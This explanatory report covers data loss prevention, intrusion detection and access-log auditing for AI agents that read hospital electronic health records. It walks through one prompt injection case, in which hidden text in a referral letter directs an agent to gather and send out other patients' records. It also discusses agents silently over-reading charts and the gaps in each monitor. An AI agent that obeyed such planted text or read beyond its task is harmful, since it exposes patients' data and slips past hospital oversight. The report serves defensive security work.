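# Data loss prevention and intrusion detection for AI systems that access clinical records

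## AI agents, clinical records and the monitoring around them

An electronic health record (EHR) is the system where a hospital, clinic or doctor's practice keeps its patients' clinical records. The US government's health IT website lists the usual contents in *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits*: demographic details, diagnoses and past illnesses, progress notes, test results, prescriptions, allergies, immunisations, radiology images, and insurance and billing data. An EHR can combine information from current and former doctors, emergency departments, pharmacies, laboratories, and school and workplace clinics, so someone who opens a chart to check one fact can learn much more about the patient.

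In the United States, most of this is protected health information (PHI), which is covered by the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which issues and enforces the privacy rules, defines PHI in its *Summary of the HIPAA Privacy Rule* as information that concerns a person's health, care or payment for care, that identifies the person or could reasonably be used to do so, and that a "covered entity" or its "business associate" holds or transmits. Covered entities are health plans, claims clearinghouses, and care providers that send claims and similar transactions electronically. Business associates are outside firms that handle PHI on a covered entity's behalf, under a contract that requires them to safeguard it. A company that runs an AI agent on a hospital's records would ordinarily be a business associate.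 HIPAA does not restrict de-identified data, so a list of kidney-function values that is PHI when it includes names and birth dates can be shared freely once every identifier is removed.

### What agents do with records in 2026

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools to complete a task. An example is a system that fetches a patient's laboratory results, chooses based on those results to fetch the medication list too, and then writes a summary. A chatbot that answers only from what the user typed is not an agent in this sense.

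The research literature gives a slightly dated picture of what such systems do. In *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026) reviewed 49 studies published between October 2023 and June 2025 and found the agents strongest at giving advice based on retrieved information. About 59% of the studies did not cover treatment planning or prescribing, and about 92% had no agent that started work in response to an event rather than a user's request.

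Commercial products have since moved quickly. Epic, the leading US vendor of EHR software, told a conference in March that more than 85% of its customers use its AI in some capacity, according to TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*. That figure is Epic's own and may include tools much simpler than an agent. Epic's main tools are Art for clinicians, Penny for billing and operations, and Emmie for patients. Its Agent Factory platform lets a hospital build its own agents and run them on its own schedule. In August Epic announced Ergo Visit, in which Art and Emmie use the record to prepare a list of topics before an appointment, and Art answers the doctor's questions during it. TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026) reported that it was live at the health system Ochsner Health and with five other physicians. The same week,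 Oracle Health, a rival vendor, added chart review to its Clinical AI Agent, which coordinates several agents. According to TechTarget's *Oracle Health upgrades AI agent with coding, charting features*, the product summarises history, laboratory results and medications from across a patient's record.

Agents from outside the EHR companies can now access the same data. On 1 September OpenAI announced a connection between Epic records and its hospital product (*Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT*, 2026). Clinicians can use it inside ChatGPT or some Epic screens (Fierce Healthcare, *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources*), and it draws together notes, laboratory results, medications and specialists' documents. In October Epic launched a feature that lets its own agents fetch information and perform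 tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). The vendor athenahealth lets patients link their records to Anthropic's Claude with their own credentials, choose what to share and withdraw access later (TechTarget, *Athenahealth, Claude team up to let patients query their EHR data*).

### How an agent reaches the record

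An agent needs a login, and the login belongs either to a person or to a program.

In the first arrangement, the agent works through the user's own session. The clinician connects her EHR account, and the agent can open what she can open. OpenAI's help page *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes a connection of this kind that is currently read-only, cannot place orders or message patients, and cannot override the permissions on a chart. Some software goes further and operates the screen itself, clicking through menus as a person would. *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) reports that Brendan Keeler of the consultancy HTD Health defended that approach at a conference session because the screen sometimes gives access to parts of a workflow that the official interfaces leave out. However, an agent clicking under a nurse's login can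 look exactly like the nurse in the access log, the record of who opened which patient's data, when, and with what action.

The alternative is a service account, a login that belongs to a program. An agent that runs overnight, with no clinician at the keyboard, will often need one. The access log then correctly identifies the program but may omit the person who wanted the data. Service accounts also tend to have broad permissions, since one program serves many users.

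With either kind of login, the agent may use a standard interface. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is the common standard for exchanging EHR data. It specifies how one system requests data from another, such as a patient's medications, and how the reply is structured. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a newer and more general standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Epic's Antonia Papajani told the same session that the company will build incoming MCP connections, through which outside agents could call functions in the EHR, on the same 2027 timetable as outgoing ones. She did not give a release month or specify which functions the connections would expose. Keeler remarked that "MCP is just an API." The protocol standardises the form of a request, but what the agent can obtain still depends on the functions and permissions behind it.

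### The path of one request

Hospitals monitor this traffic mostly with tools that predate agents. Data loss prevention (DLP) software detects sensitive data, such as a Social Security number, and warns, redacts or blocks when the data are about to be sent somewhere policy forbids. An intrusion detection system (IDS) checks network traffic or logs for signs of attack or abnormal behaviour and raises an alert; an intrusion prevention system (IPS) also blocks the activity. In access-log review, privacy staff or their software search the log afterwards for records opened without good reason. Both an IDS and log-review software may compare new activity with a behaviour baseline, a statistical description of what is normal for that user or department.

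AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has published the most concrete description available of where patient data travel when an AI agent handles a request. In its example, a caseworker has an agent assess a prior authorisation (an insurer's advance approval) for an MRI scan of the lower back. A doctor would be making a comparable request by asking an agent whether a patient's diabetes medication is still safe given her kidney function. AWS sells the controls it recommends and reports no measurements of how well they work.

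The doctor types her question and perhaps pastes in a paragraph from a note. Patient data enter the agent at this step. A DLP filter on her workstation or at the entrance to the agent can inspect the text and mask or block it. A network IDS logs the connection to the agent's server and the volume of traffic, but encryption normally hides the content unless the hospital decrypts the traffic in transit. The agent has not opened any records yet, so the access log has no new entry.

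The model then produces a tool call, a structured request to a piece of software, in this case for the patient's laboratory results. Before the program around the model carries out the call, a pre-execution gate can decide whether to allow it. In AWS's version, a written policy lets the prior-authorisation agent call the eligibility tool but not the billing tool, and the system logs every denial. DLP contributes little at this point because a request for the results of record number 40817 contains almost nothing sensitive.

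Next the EHR checks the account's permissions, returns the data and writes an entry in the access log. Log review depends on how detailed this entry is, because a tool may return much more data than the question required. In the AWS example, the eligibility tool returns the member's full record, including Social Security number, address and claims history, when the caseworker needs only the coverage status and the insurer's network. A log that records only "record opened" doesn't show how many fields the tool returned. AWS's remedy is to make the tool return fewer fields and verify the human user's identity before it discloses a record, so that the agent's own authority is not enough.

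The returned data go into the model's context, the text that the model works from when it produces its next step. If an outside company runs the model, the data have left the hospital's systems before the model has written an answer. DLP could inspect this transfer, but the hospital has approved the destination, and a rule that blocked all PHI on this path would stop the agent from working. Data can also enter the context from places that the EHR does not log. AWS gives the example of a case note uploaded by mistake to the agent's library of policy documents, so that a search for the rules on MRI scans returns an unrelated patient's note. Some agents also keep a memory between turns, which is another store of patient data with its own retention period.

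The agent may repeat this loop many times, making another tool call for the medication list, another for old notes, and so on. One question from the doctor can produce dozens of log entries.

A filter can inspect the agent's final answer for identifiers and redact them, and a DLP product for chatbots would naturally do this. But an answer without identifiers is only weak evidence that the agent didn't retrieve any. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, point out that a competent reply to a clinical question may omit the patient's identifiers whether or not the agent retrieved them. They use the term silent access for cases where an agent retrieves patient identifiers that never appear in its final answer. An output filter cannot detect silent access because the answer contains no identifiers to match.

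Finally, the agent may send something onward, such as a referral letter, a message to the patient or a submission to an insurer. Conventional DLP and network monitoring work best here because the data cross a boundary that the hospital already watches. This is also the last chance to stop an action. AWS has the agent pause before any approval, denial or submission until a person confirms it, on the grounds that permission to use a submission tool does not mean the agent should use it unattended. A read-only connection removes the risk that the agent changes the record, but not the risk that the doctor copies the answer somewhere else.

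The agent's software may write a trace log of prompts, tool calls and responses. An investigator would want this log, but it is also a second copy of the patient data. *SoK* (Tahera, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026), a review of privacy threats to language models in healthcare, describes the same problem in data preparation, where engineers keep identifiers for debugging and the identifiers then spread into intermediate tables and logs. AWS masks PHI as log entries arrive and later scans the stored logs for anything the masking missed.

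### The minimum necessary standard

Whether an agent has read too much depends on how much it was entitled to read, and HIPAA allows more than most people expect. Under the minimum necessary standard, which HHS describes in *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, covered entities must take reasonable steps to limit their use and disclosure of PHI, and their requests for it, to what the purpose requires. The standard does not apply to disclosures to the patient, to uses the patient has authorised, or when a care provider requests or receives records for treatment, which HHS defines broadly enough to include coordinating care and consulting another provider. It does apply to a hospital's internal uses for treatment, but HHS's FAQ *Won't the HIPAA Privacy Rule's minimum necessary restrictions impede the delivery of quality health care* explains that a hospital may comply through role-based policies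 that give clinicians entire records, without reviewing each use. An agent that works under a doctor's role can therefore open a whole chart to answer a question about one laboratory value without obviously breaking the rule. Lee and colleagues accept this, and treat "did the task need this tool call?" as a stricter rule that an institution may choose to impose on its agents, not as a legal test.

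### Four things that monitoring may have to catch

People who buy monitoring for AI often use the word "leak" for at least four different kinds of event. A tool that handles one of them well can be useless for another.

A staff member pastes records into an outside AI tool. They are authorised to see the records but not to send them there. Usually they mean no harm. Tahera and colleagues note that clinical staff export patient data through informal channels for ordinary purposes such as shift handovers. The access log shows that a chart was opened normally, and the misuse happens afterwards in a browser window. DLP suits this case because recognisable data are moving to a forbidden destination.

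An outsider who logs in with stolen credentials has the real user's permissions. The outsider might open charts directly or have the user's agent do it, which would be quicker. The signs are an unfamiliar device or location, odd hours, and patients with whom the real user has no connection. An IDS or a behaviour baseline may detect these. Stronger authentication, such as a one-time code sent to the user's phone, may prevent the login.

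In a prompt injection attack, someone places text where a language model will process it, and the model treats the text as a command. The attack works because the model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text, with no reliable marker between them. For example, a referral letter might contain an instruction, in white type on a white page, to collect other patients' records and send them to an outside address. A doctor could trigger the attack just by asking the agent to summarise the letter. A filter may catch the instruction before it enters the model's context. If it doesn't, the access log will show the collection of records as authorised reading, because the agent's login is genuine, and the attack is most likely to be detected when the agent sends the records out.

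The last case is an agent that has valid permissions but reads more than its task requires. This can happen without an attacker or an outgoing message. For example, a doctor asks which of her patients are overdue for a blood test, and the agent opens four thousand complete charts when it could have queried a single date field. This is authorised bulk access, which means reading many records with valid permissions, whether or not the task needs them. DLP detects no forbidden destination, an IDS detects no attack, and each entry in the access log is valid. The only problem is that the agent read too much for the task, and the log may not record what the task was.

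The last three can look identical in the access log, because in each a valid account opened many charts. Telling them apart requires information from another source, such as the user's device, the text the agent had just processed, or the original request.

### Recall, precision and false-positive rate

Three measures describe how well a monitor performs. Recall is the share of misuse that the monitor flags. Precision is the share of flagged activity that is misuse. The false-positive rate is the share of proper activity that the monitor flags.

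In a hypothetical hospital, AI agents complete 1,000 sessions in a day, and 10 of them involve misuse. The monitor flags 50 sessions, of which 8 are misuse and 42 are proper work.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 8 of 10 misuse sessions flagged | 80% |
| Precision | 8 of 50 flags correct | 16% |
| False-positive rate | 42 of 990 proper sessions flagged | about 4.2% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise this product as catching 80% of misuse with a false-positive rate of about 4%, yet five in every six alerts that the privacy officer reviews would be false alarms. A claim about a monitor is hard to interpret if it gives only the detection and false-positive rates, or only the share of alerts that are false.

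All three calculations also assume that somebody knows which 10 sessions were misuse. An investigation can usually establish this for stolen credentials. Over-reading is harder to identify because a reviewer has to judge what each task required, and real access logs have no labels. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the tasks themselves and deciding beforehand which ones needed a patient's identifiers, but no clinician checked their labels.

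## How the tools inspect content and traffic

DLP software has to classify text as patient data before it can warn about, redact or block it. Products combine several methods to do this. To compare them, suppose a doctor pastes this invented note into an AI assistant that the hospital has not approved: "Ruth Okafor, MRN 40817, admitted 14 March 2026 with acute kidney injury." MRN stands for medical record number.

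### Five ways to recognise patient data

The method that takes the least computation is pattern matching, which uses rules about the shape of a string. One rule might match "MRN" followed by five to eight digits, and another a day, a month and a four-digit year. Together they would flag the record number and the admission date but miss the name Ruth Okafor, because names have no fixed shape. Patterns also flag strings that only resemble patient data. A rule that matched five to eight digits without requiring "MRN" in front would flag the record number 40817, but it could also flag a ZIP code or an invoice number.

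A checksum removes some of these false matches. Britain's NHS number, for example, has ten digits, and the last is calculated from the other nine. The software multiplies the first nine digits by 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 2, adds the results, divides by 11, and subtracts the remainder from 11. A result of 11 becomes 0, and the NHS does not issue numbers that give 10. For 943 476 591, the sum is 299 and the remainder is 2, so the final digit must be 9. A random ten-digit string passes this test about one time in eleven. US Social Security numbers have no check digit, and a hospital's own record numbers may not have one, so a rule for either has to rely on nearby words.

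Two 2026 studies tested patterns alone. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) ran them on 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital in Houston. The patterns found 57.4% of the identifiers (recall), and 96.4% of what they flagged was correct (precision). In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, Burkin (2026) reported only 25.7% recall and 87.1% precision on intensive-care nursing notes. Part of the gap is probably due to dates, which are easy to match with patterns and made up 72% of the identifiers in the Houston notes.

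Exact matching uses the hospital's own patient list. The hospital exports a table of details such as names, record numbers and birth dates, and software runs each entry through a hash function, which turns it into a fixed-length code. The DLP system stores only the codes. It hashes the words and numbers in outgoing text the same way and looks for matches in the table. A sensible rule requires two matches from the same patient's row. "Okafor" and "40817" would meet that rule, and would be very unlikely to do so by coincidence. The admission date alone wouldn't identify a patient, since it would match everyone admitted that day.

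This method fails when the doctor misspells the name as "Okafur", or when Ruth Okafor registered after the hospital last refreshed the table. The table also needs protection, because a thief could hash all one billion possible nine-digit numbers and compare the results unless the hospital mixes a secret value into every hash. Evidence on how much a patient list helps is limited. TiDE, a Stanford system for removing identifiers from notes, can use a list of each patient's known details. Palacios and colleagues tested it with and without the list on 49 notes containing mostly standard kinds of identifiers, and recall was about 97% either way.

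Document fingerprinting detects copied text. The software splits a document into overlapping runs of, say, eight words, hashes each run and keeps a sample of the hashes. If outgoing text shares enough hashes with a registered document, the software treats it as a copy. This works well for a long report or a standard referral form. Ruth Okafor's note has only twelve words and so only five runs, which is probably too few to trigger a match even if the hospital had registered it. Changing every eighth word of a longer document would defeat the method, because every run would then contain a changed word. The hospital also has to register every new document, including the notes that clinicians write all day.

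Trained entity recognisers are language models, usually small ones, that label each word as a name, a date, a hospital or nothing of interest, based on the words around it. A decent one should find all three identifiers in the note, including the name. The drawbacks are computing time and false alarms. When Palacios and colleagues added a general-purpose recogniser to their patterns, recall rose from 57.4% to 77.3%, but precision fell from 96.4% to 34.4% because the recogniser labelled drugs, diagnoses and parts of the body as named entities. A hospital can also use a large language model with written instructions for this, which is slower but usually more accurate.

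A person or a program gives a file a sensitivity label, such as "Highly confidential", and the DLP software acts on the label without reading the text. The method depends on correctly labelling a great many files. The label also belongs to the file, so when a doctor copies a sentence from a labelled document into a chat window, the sentence normally arrives without a label.

### A paraphrase with no identifiers

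Suppose the doctor instead types, "The woman who gave her brother a kidney in the county's first living-donor transplant was back this spring, and her remaining kidney is failing."

Anyone who read the local paper at the time could identify the patient from the sentence, but it contains no number that matches a pattern, no value from the patient table, and no run of words shared with her chart. A recogniser might mark "this spring", which is harmless. The tools could catch the sentence only if the doctor were writing it in a file with a sensitivity label.

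The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, treats rewording mainly as a deliberate way to evade filters. Its *Data Loss Prevention and Data Security Posture Management in Healthcare* (2026) warns that attackers may replace "carcinoma" with "malignancy" so that a filter misses the diagnosis. But AI agents can reword records without anyone intending to evade a filter. A language model paraphrases when it summarises, and a good summary of a rare case can easily drop the name and keep everything that makes the case recognisable.

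Such text can still be PHI, since HHS's definition covers information that could reasonably identify a person. Tahera and colleagues list age, location, ethnicity and rare conditions among the details that attackers combine to identify someone. Palacios and colleagues recount a 2013 exercise that used Washington State hospital discharge data without names or addresses. The researcher compared the data with news reports and uniquely matched 35 of 81 named patients to their records. A large language model might be able to judge whether a passage points to one person, but the recent accuracy tests don't measure this because they count marked words and numbers.

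### How accurate the recognisers are

Most of the evidence comes from de-identification, the removal of identifiers from notes before researchers use them. These tests measure recall and precision per identifier, not per agent session.

Besides the Houston and nursing-note tests, four recent ones are useful. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) used 3,650 clinician-labelled records from a UK hospital group. *Improving the Performance of Radiology Report De-identification with Large-Scale Training* (Prakash, Attias and colleagues, 2025) compared three cloud companies' detectors on 1,023 University of Pennsylvania radiology reports in which invented identifiers replaced the real ones. *SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026) built a varied set of 1,381 Stanford notes and used a large model's output to train a small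 one that a hospital can run itself. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) tested the speed and accuracy of several tools, including Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector.

| Test | Text | Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palacios and colleagues | Cancer notes, Houston | OpenMed, a trained recogniser | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with instructions | 96.0% | 88.3% |
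| Burkin | Nursing notes, Boston | Stanford/Penn recogniser | 96.1% | 63.6% |
| | | Patterns and a local language model | 96.5% | 83.2% |
| | | The same plus a clinical recogniser | 98.9% | 54.3% |
| | | OpenAI Privacy Filter | 32.9% | 59.2% |
| Kuo and colleagues | Mixed records, UK | Microsoft Azure service | 95.0% | 92.8% |
| Prakash and colleagues | Radiology reports, Pennsylvania | Microsoft Azure service | 79.5% | 70.4% |
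| | | Amazon Comprehend Medical | 77.3% | 73.6% |
| | | Google Cloud | 73.7% | 55.3% |
| Posada and colleagues | Mixed notes, Stanford | Small model taught by a large one | 88% | 89% |
| Zambare and colleagues | Discharge summaries, Boston | Microsoft Presidio | 91% | 61% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because each test uses its own text and its own rules for what counts as a match. Microsoft's Azure service appears twice, with recall of 95% and about 80%. The lower figure comes from the Pennsylvania test, where the scoring favoured the researchers' own model, so I would not attribute the difference simply to a failure by Azure.

 

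Prakash and colleagues inserted the invented identifiers wherever their model had found a real one, then scored the cloud services against that model's labels. The UK result has a different weakness. Only 31 of the 6,901 names in those records belonged to patients, and nearly all the rest belonged to staff, so the high score is weak evidence that the service finds patients' names.

The answer keys also have gaps. The language models tested in Houston redacted 414 items that the human annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of them, from the ten notes with the most disagreement, and judged every one to be PHI. Most were local terms, such as "TCH" for the hospital and codes for its operating rooms. After the researchers corrected the key for those ten notes, Sonnet 4.6's recall with the basic instructions fell from 97.2% to 84.7%. These were the worst notes, so the average error is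 smaller, but other published recall figures may be too high for the same reason.

Accuracy usually drops when a recogniser is used at another hospital. Posada and colleagues ran their Stanford model on i2b2 2014, an older public set of notes from a different institution. Recall for doctors' names fell from 90% to 85%, for patients' names from 88% to 79%, and for hospital names from 79% to 39%. They also cite a 2019 study in which a model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.96 to 0.86 between institutions. Burkin cites a worse case from 2023, in which a recogniser trained on i2b2 notes found 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes where dictionary-based tools found 97%.

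Accuracy can differ even between departments. In the UK test, GPT-4 scored an F1 of 0.949 on general histopathology reports and 0.672 on reports of bone and joint X-rays. Local tuning helps, but it can make a tool worse at finding other kinds of identifier. When Kuo and colleagues tuned a tool called AnonCAT on local examples, its recall for phone numbers rose from 24% to 99% as it learned the format of internal extensions and pagers, but its recall for names fell from 98% to 79%. In Houston, Sonnet 4.6 found 48 of the 61 local identifiers it had missed after researchers added four kinds of local identifier to its instructions, but they had chosen those four kinds by studying its errors on the same notes.

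How much a recogniser's errors matter depends on whether the hospital uses it to block text or to redact it. Suppose a recogniser finds each identifier 80% of the time, and its misses are independent. A note with three identifiers gets past a blocking rule only if the recogniser misses all three, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Redaction works only if it finds all three, which happens 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Real misses are not independent, since a recogniser that misses an unusual surname once will probably miss it again. Still, a hospital that relies on redaction before an agent reads its notes needs a much better recogniser than one that wants to stop staff pasting charts into a public chatbot. However, a single false match can cause a blocking rule to stop a harmless message.

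Speed also limits the choice of tool. On Zambare and colleagues' hardware, Presidio processed 4,931 words a second and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model processed 10. The Llama model would take 50 seconds to check a 500-word note, far too slow for a filter in front of a chat window. Burkin's smaller model, running on one workstation, took 0.4 seconds for a nursing note and 7.5 seconds for a discharge summary. Running the model locally also lets the hospital check a note without sending it to another company. When asked to check its own findings, the model discarded about a quarter of the true identifiers.

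The tests above support the claim that language models find more identifiers than pattern matching does, but they tested recognisers on clinical notes, and a complete DLP product may perform better or worse. Vendors often make the broader claim that AI has largely fixed the accuracy of DLP. The Cloud Security Alliance similarly states that AI-driven DLP "significantly improves accuracy" over keywords, but it gives no figures and illustrates its paper with vendors' product screens.

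### Where DLP can act

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, software that recognises patient data can do four things before the data leave: record the event, block the transfer, encrypt the data or quarantine them. Which of these it can do depends on where it runs.

DLP software on the doctor's laptop can read text before the browser encrypts it. It can stop a paste into a website, a copy to a USB stick or a print job, and show a warning that explains why. It does not cover personal phones unless the hospital has installed it on them.

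An email gateway handles messages after the sender presses "send". A delay of a few seconds does no harm, so the gateway can run slower checks, hold a message for review, remove an attachment or force encryption. A web gateway sits between the hospital's network and the internet. It can block a whole site by address, but it has to decrypt the traffic to read what a user uploads. Chatbot traffic is harder to inspect because many chatbots exchange text over a connection that stays open, and users can upload photographs of documents. The Cloud Security Alliance advises buyers to check that a product can follow such connections and read text in images.

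DLP can also scan files already in a cloud storage service through the service's programming interface. For example, it can find a patient spreadsheet that someone shared by public link last month and remove the link, but it cannot undo a download.

The last place to inspect content is inside the assistant, where a filter can block a prompt, keep certain documents away from the model or redact the answer. This may be the only option for an agent that runs overnight on a server, because no one is typing on a laptop and the agent may send no email. A filter on the answer will still miss records that the agent reads but leaves out of its answer.

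### Microsoft Purview's controls for Copilot

Purview, Microsoft's data protection suite, can apply DLP policies to Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. According to Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations*, Copilot has its own policy location, separate from those for email, stored files and Teams chats. An administrator who has already set up DLP for email must therefore write another policy for Copilot. The same guidance covers Agent 365, Microsoft's platform for managing AI agents.

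One control lets an administrator choose a sensitivity label, and Copilot then leaves the content of files with that label out of its answers. Microsoft stated that in the preview version, such a file could still appear among an answer's citations. This gap matters more for a hospital than for most businesses, because a hospital's file names may contain a patient's name and diagnosis.

A newer control checks Copilot prompts against sensitive information types, which are Microsoft's detectors for particular kinds of data (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Purview Launches New DLP Policy to Control Copilot Prompts*, 2025). In a notice to administrators, Microsoft (2025) said that Copilot would not respond to a matching prompt or use it for a web search, and that the worldwide release was scheduled to begin in late March 2026. Microsoft also describes a narrower setting, in preview, that blocks external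 web searches when a prompt contains sensitive data.

Microsoft's examples of sensitive information types are credit card, passport and Social Security numbers, along with custom types that an organisation defines. Ruth Okafor's five-digit record number is in a local format, so the hospital would probably have to define a custom type for it. The sentence about the kidney donor would pass undetected. Hospitals that want clinicians to use Copilot for patient care also face an awkward choice, because a detector broad enough to catch every patient's name would block many prompts that doctors have good reason to type.

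Microsoft ships the default policy in simulation mode, which only logs matches, so a hospital could have the policy in place for months without blocking a single prompt. Simulation is reasonable for counting false alarms before blocking starts, provided somebody reads the log and then changes the setting. Even an active policy works only if the software applies it, which Copilot failed to do in January 2026. These policies also do not cover an agent that runs inside Epic's software, because it does not pass through Copilot.

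### Network intrusion detection and prevention

A network IDS usually works on a copy of the traffic from a network switch, which is why it cannot stop anything by itself.

A signature-based IDS compares traffic with descriptions of known attacks, called signatures. A signature might be the exact bytes that a piece of malware sends to contact its operator, or the address of a server that criminals have used before. The alerts are fairly precise and easy to explain, but this method only detects attacks that someone has already analysed. It misses an attacker who logs in with a nurse's real password and opens charts through the normal screen, because that traffic doesn't match any signature.

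An anomaly-based IDS compares traffic with a baseline. If a workstation that normally sends 20 megabytes a day sends 5 gigabytes, the IDS raises an alert. This can catch an attack that nobody has described before, but it will also flag legitimate transfers, such as the radiology department moving its archive. The baseline covers machines, addresses and volumes, whereas baselines built from access logs cover people and the charts they open.

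An IPS sits in the path of the traffic, so it can drop a connection as well as report it. It has to act within milliseconds, and in a hospital, wrongly blocking a connection might cut off laboratory results. That is a good reason to let it block only on precise signatures and have it alert a person to other suspicious traffic. The hospital also has to decide whether traffic stops or continues without inspection if the IPS fails.

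These tools are still useful for monitoring AI agents. If hidden text in a referral letter leads an agent to send records to an unfamiliar server, an IDS can flag the new address, and an IPS that allows only approved addresses would block the connection. The tools have more difficulty with traffic between the agent and the systems it is supposed to use.

### Encryption, approved destinations and vendors' servers

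Nearly all of that traffic is encrypted. Without decryption, an IDS or network DLP tool can see only the addresses at each end, the size and timing of the messages, and often the server's name.

A hospital can inspect encrypted traffic by installing its own certificate on its computers, which lets a gateway decrypt each connection, check the content and encrypt it again. This takes computing power, and it makes the gateway an attractive target because patient data from across the hospital pass through it in readable form. Some programs accept only the original server's certificate and refuse to connect through such a gateway. Administrators then have to exempt these programs from inspection, even though they may carry patient data.

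Once the hospital has approved an AI company's servers as a destination for PHI, its DLP and IPS can still measure the volume of traffic, but volume is a poor guide to how many patients' records an agent has read. If the text of an average chart takes up 50 kilobytes, 4,000 charts total 200 megabytes, about the size of one CT scan with 400 images. In a hospital that sends scans to outside specialists, an alarm triggered by transfers of that size would go off throughout the day unless the agent's connection had its own baseline.

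When a vendor hosts both the EHR and the agent, the hospital's network may carry only the doctor's question and the final answer. The agent's tool calls and the records they return stay inside the vendor's data centre, so the hospital's DLP and IDS cannot inspect them, even if the hospital decrypts traffic at its gateway. The hospital can ask the vendor to run equivalent checks, or it can work from whatever logs the vendor provides.

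## What studies of hospital access logs found

When the EHR vendor also hosts the agent, the access log may be the hospital's only evidence of what the agent read. Researchers have looked for misuse in these logs for well over a decade, but the main studies that used real logs date from 2011 to 2013, long before AI agents opened charts. These studies are useful for explaining the methods but are a poor guide to the accuracy of products on sale in 2026.

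### Why hospitals check access afterwards

Hospitals typically let clinicians open many more charts than those of their own patients, because nobody can reliably list those patients in advance. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, point out that residents and medical students can change departments as often as once a week, and that refusing someone a chart can harm the patient. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage*, found that even in a small unit, a neonatal intensive care unit, 3,303 workers had acted on the records of 382 patients in four months.

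Some hospitals restrict access to records but let staff override the restriction in an emergency, which is known as "breaking the glass". Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021) explain in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* that the hospital must then check each override for abuse, which can be a lot of work. *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* describes a university medical center that sorted more than 60,000 real transactions into plausible and questionable ones, so that its data protection officer could concentrate on the questionable ones instead of random samples.

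Broad access lets staff open records they have no reason to see. *Specializing network analysis to detect anomalous insider actions* (Chen, Nyemba and colleagues, 2012) describes such misuse by authorised users as a side effect of the flexibility that teams need. In 2008, for example, hospital employees opened Britney Spears's records without a proper reason. Fabbri and LeFevre wrote in 2011 that hospitals commonly investigated only after a complaint, or monitored the charts of famous patients. The logs were too large for anyone to read in full. The University of Michigan's hospital system alone added more than four million rows a week.

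### What a log row contains

Li and colleagues printed some rows from an Epic log. These three, with the action codes put into plain English, come from one worker's visit to one chart:

| Worker | Patient | Action | Time on 5 April 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Saved flowsheet data | 2:14:25 |
| A | 1 | Opened the list of encounters | 2:15:00 |
| A | 1 | Opened the medications tab | 2:22:23 |

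The last row records that worker A opened the medications tab, but not which drugs appeared on the screen or why A wanted to see them. More rows wouldn't reveal much about A's reason. The neonatal unit's log had about 2.84 million rows, or some 7,400 per patient, and covered 650 kinds of action, but none of the four fields in each row recorded a reason.

CareWeb, Michigan's EHR at the time of the 2011 study, had the same four fields. Other parts of the EHR, such as the appointment book, often contain the reason for an access.

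### Explanation-based auditing

Fabbri and LeFevre wrote software that looks in a hospital's database for the reason someone opened a patient's chart. They wanted to help patients who ask who has opened their charts and get a list of mostly unfamiliar names, with no explanation of why those people were there. The hospital could make staff type a reason each time, but this would take up a lot of clinicians' time.

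An access counts as explained if the database contains a path from the patient in the log row to the user in that row. Each step either moves between two columns of the same table or matches a value in one table with a value in another. An explanation template is a query that finds every access with a particular kind of path.

Suppose Ruth Okafor has an appointment with Dr Shah, and the log shows that Dr Shah opened her chart. The path runs from Okafor in the log to Okafor in the appointments table, across to the doctor's name in that appointment, and back to Dr Shah in the log. In SQL, the usual language for database queries, a version of this template is:

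```
SELECT Log.row_id, Appointments.date
FROM Log JOIN Appointments
  ON Log.patient = Appointments.patient
 AND Log.user = Appointments.doctor
```

The software can turn each result into a sentence such as "Ruth Okafor had an appointment with Dr Shah on 20 April." An appointment with another doctor would not explain Dr Shah's access, because the path would not reach him. A longer template that adds the staff directory could explain the access if Okafor had an appointment with Dr Mensah, who works in the same department as Dr Shah. Another template explains an access by showing that the same user opened the same chart before.

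Hospitals have too many tables for one administrator to think of every template, so Fabbri and LeFevre also automated the search. Their program starts at the patient column and adds one link at a time. It drops a path once it covers less than 1% of accesses, because adding links cannot increase coverage. On six days of Michigan data, the program found 277 templates, few enough for an administrator to review before using them.

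### Which templates carried the 94%

The Michigan test used one week of de-identified CareWeb data, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. The researchers also had records of appointments, visits and documents, and later added laboratory, medication and radiology orders. They concluded that they could explain over 94% of accesses. The result depends heavily on which accesses and which templates one counts:

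| Templates | Accesses tested | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment, visit or document with that user, or repeat access | All, whole week | 90% |
| Appointment, visit or document with that user | First accesses, whole week | about 11% |
| The templates in the first row, plus inferred work groups | All, seventh day | over 94% |
| Templates found automatically, including orders and groups | First accesses, seventh day | about 73% |

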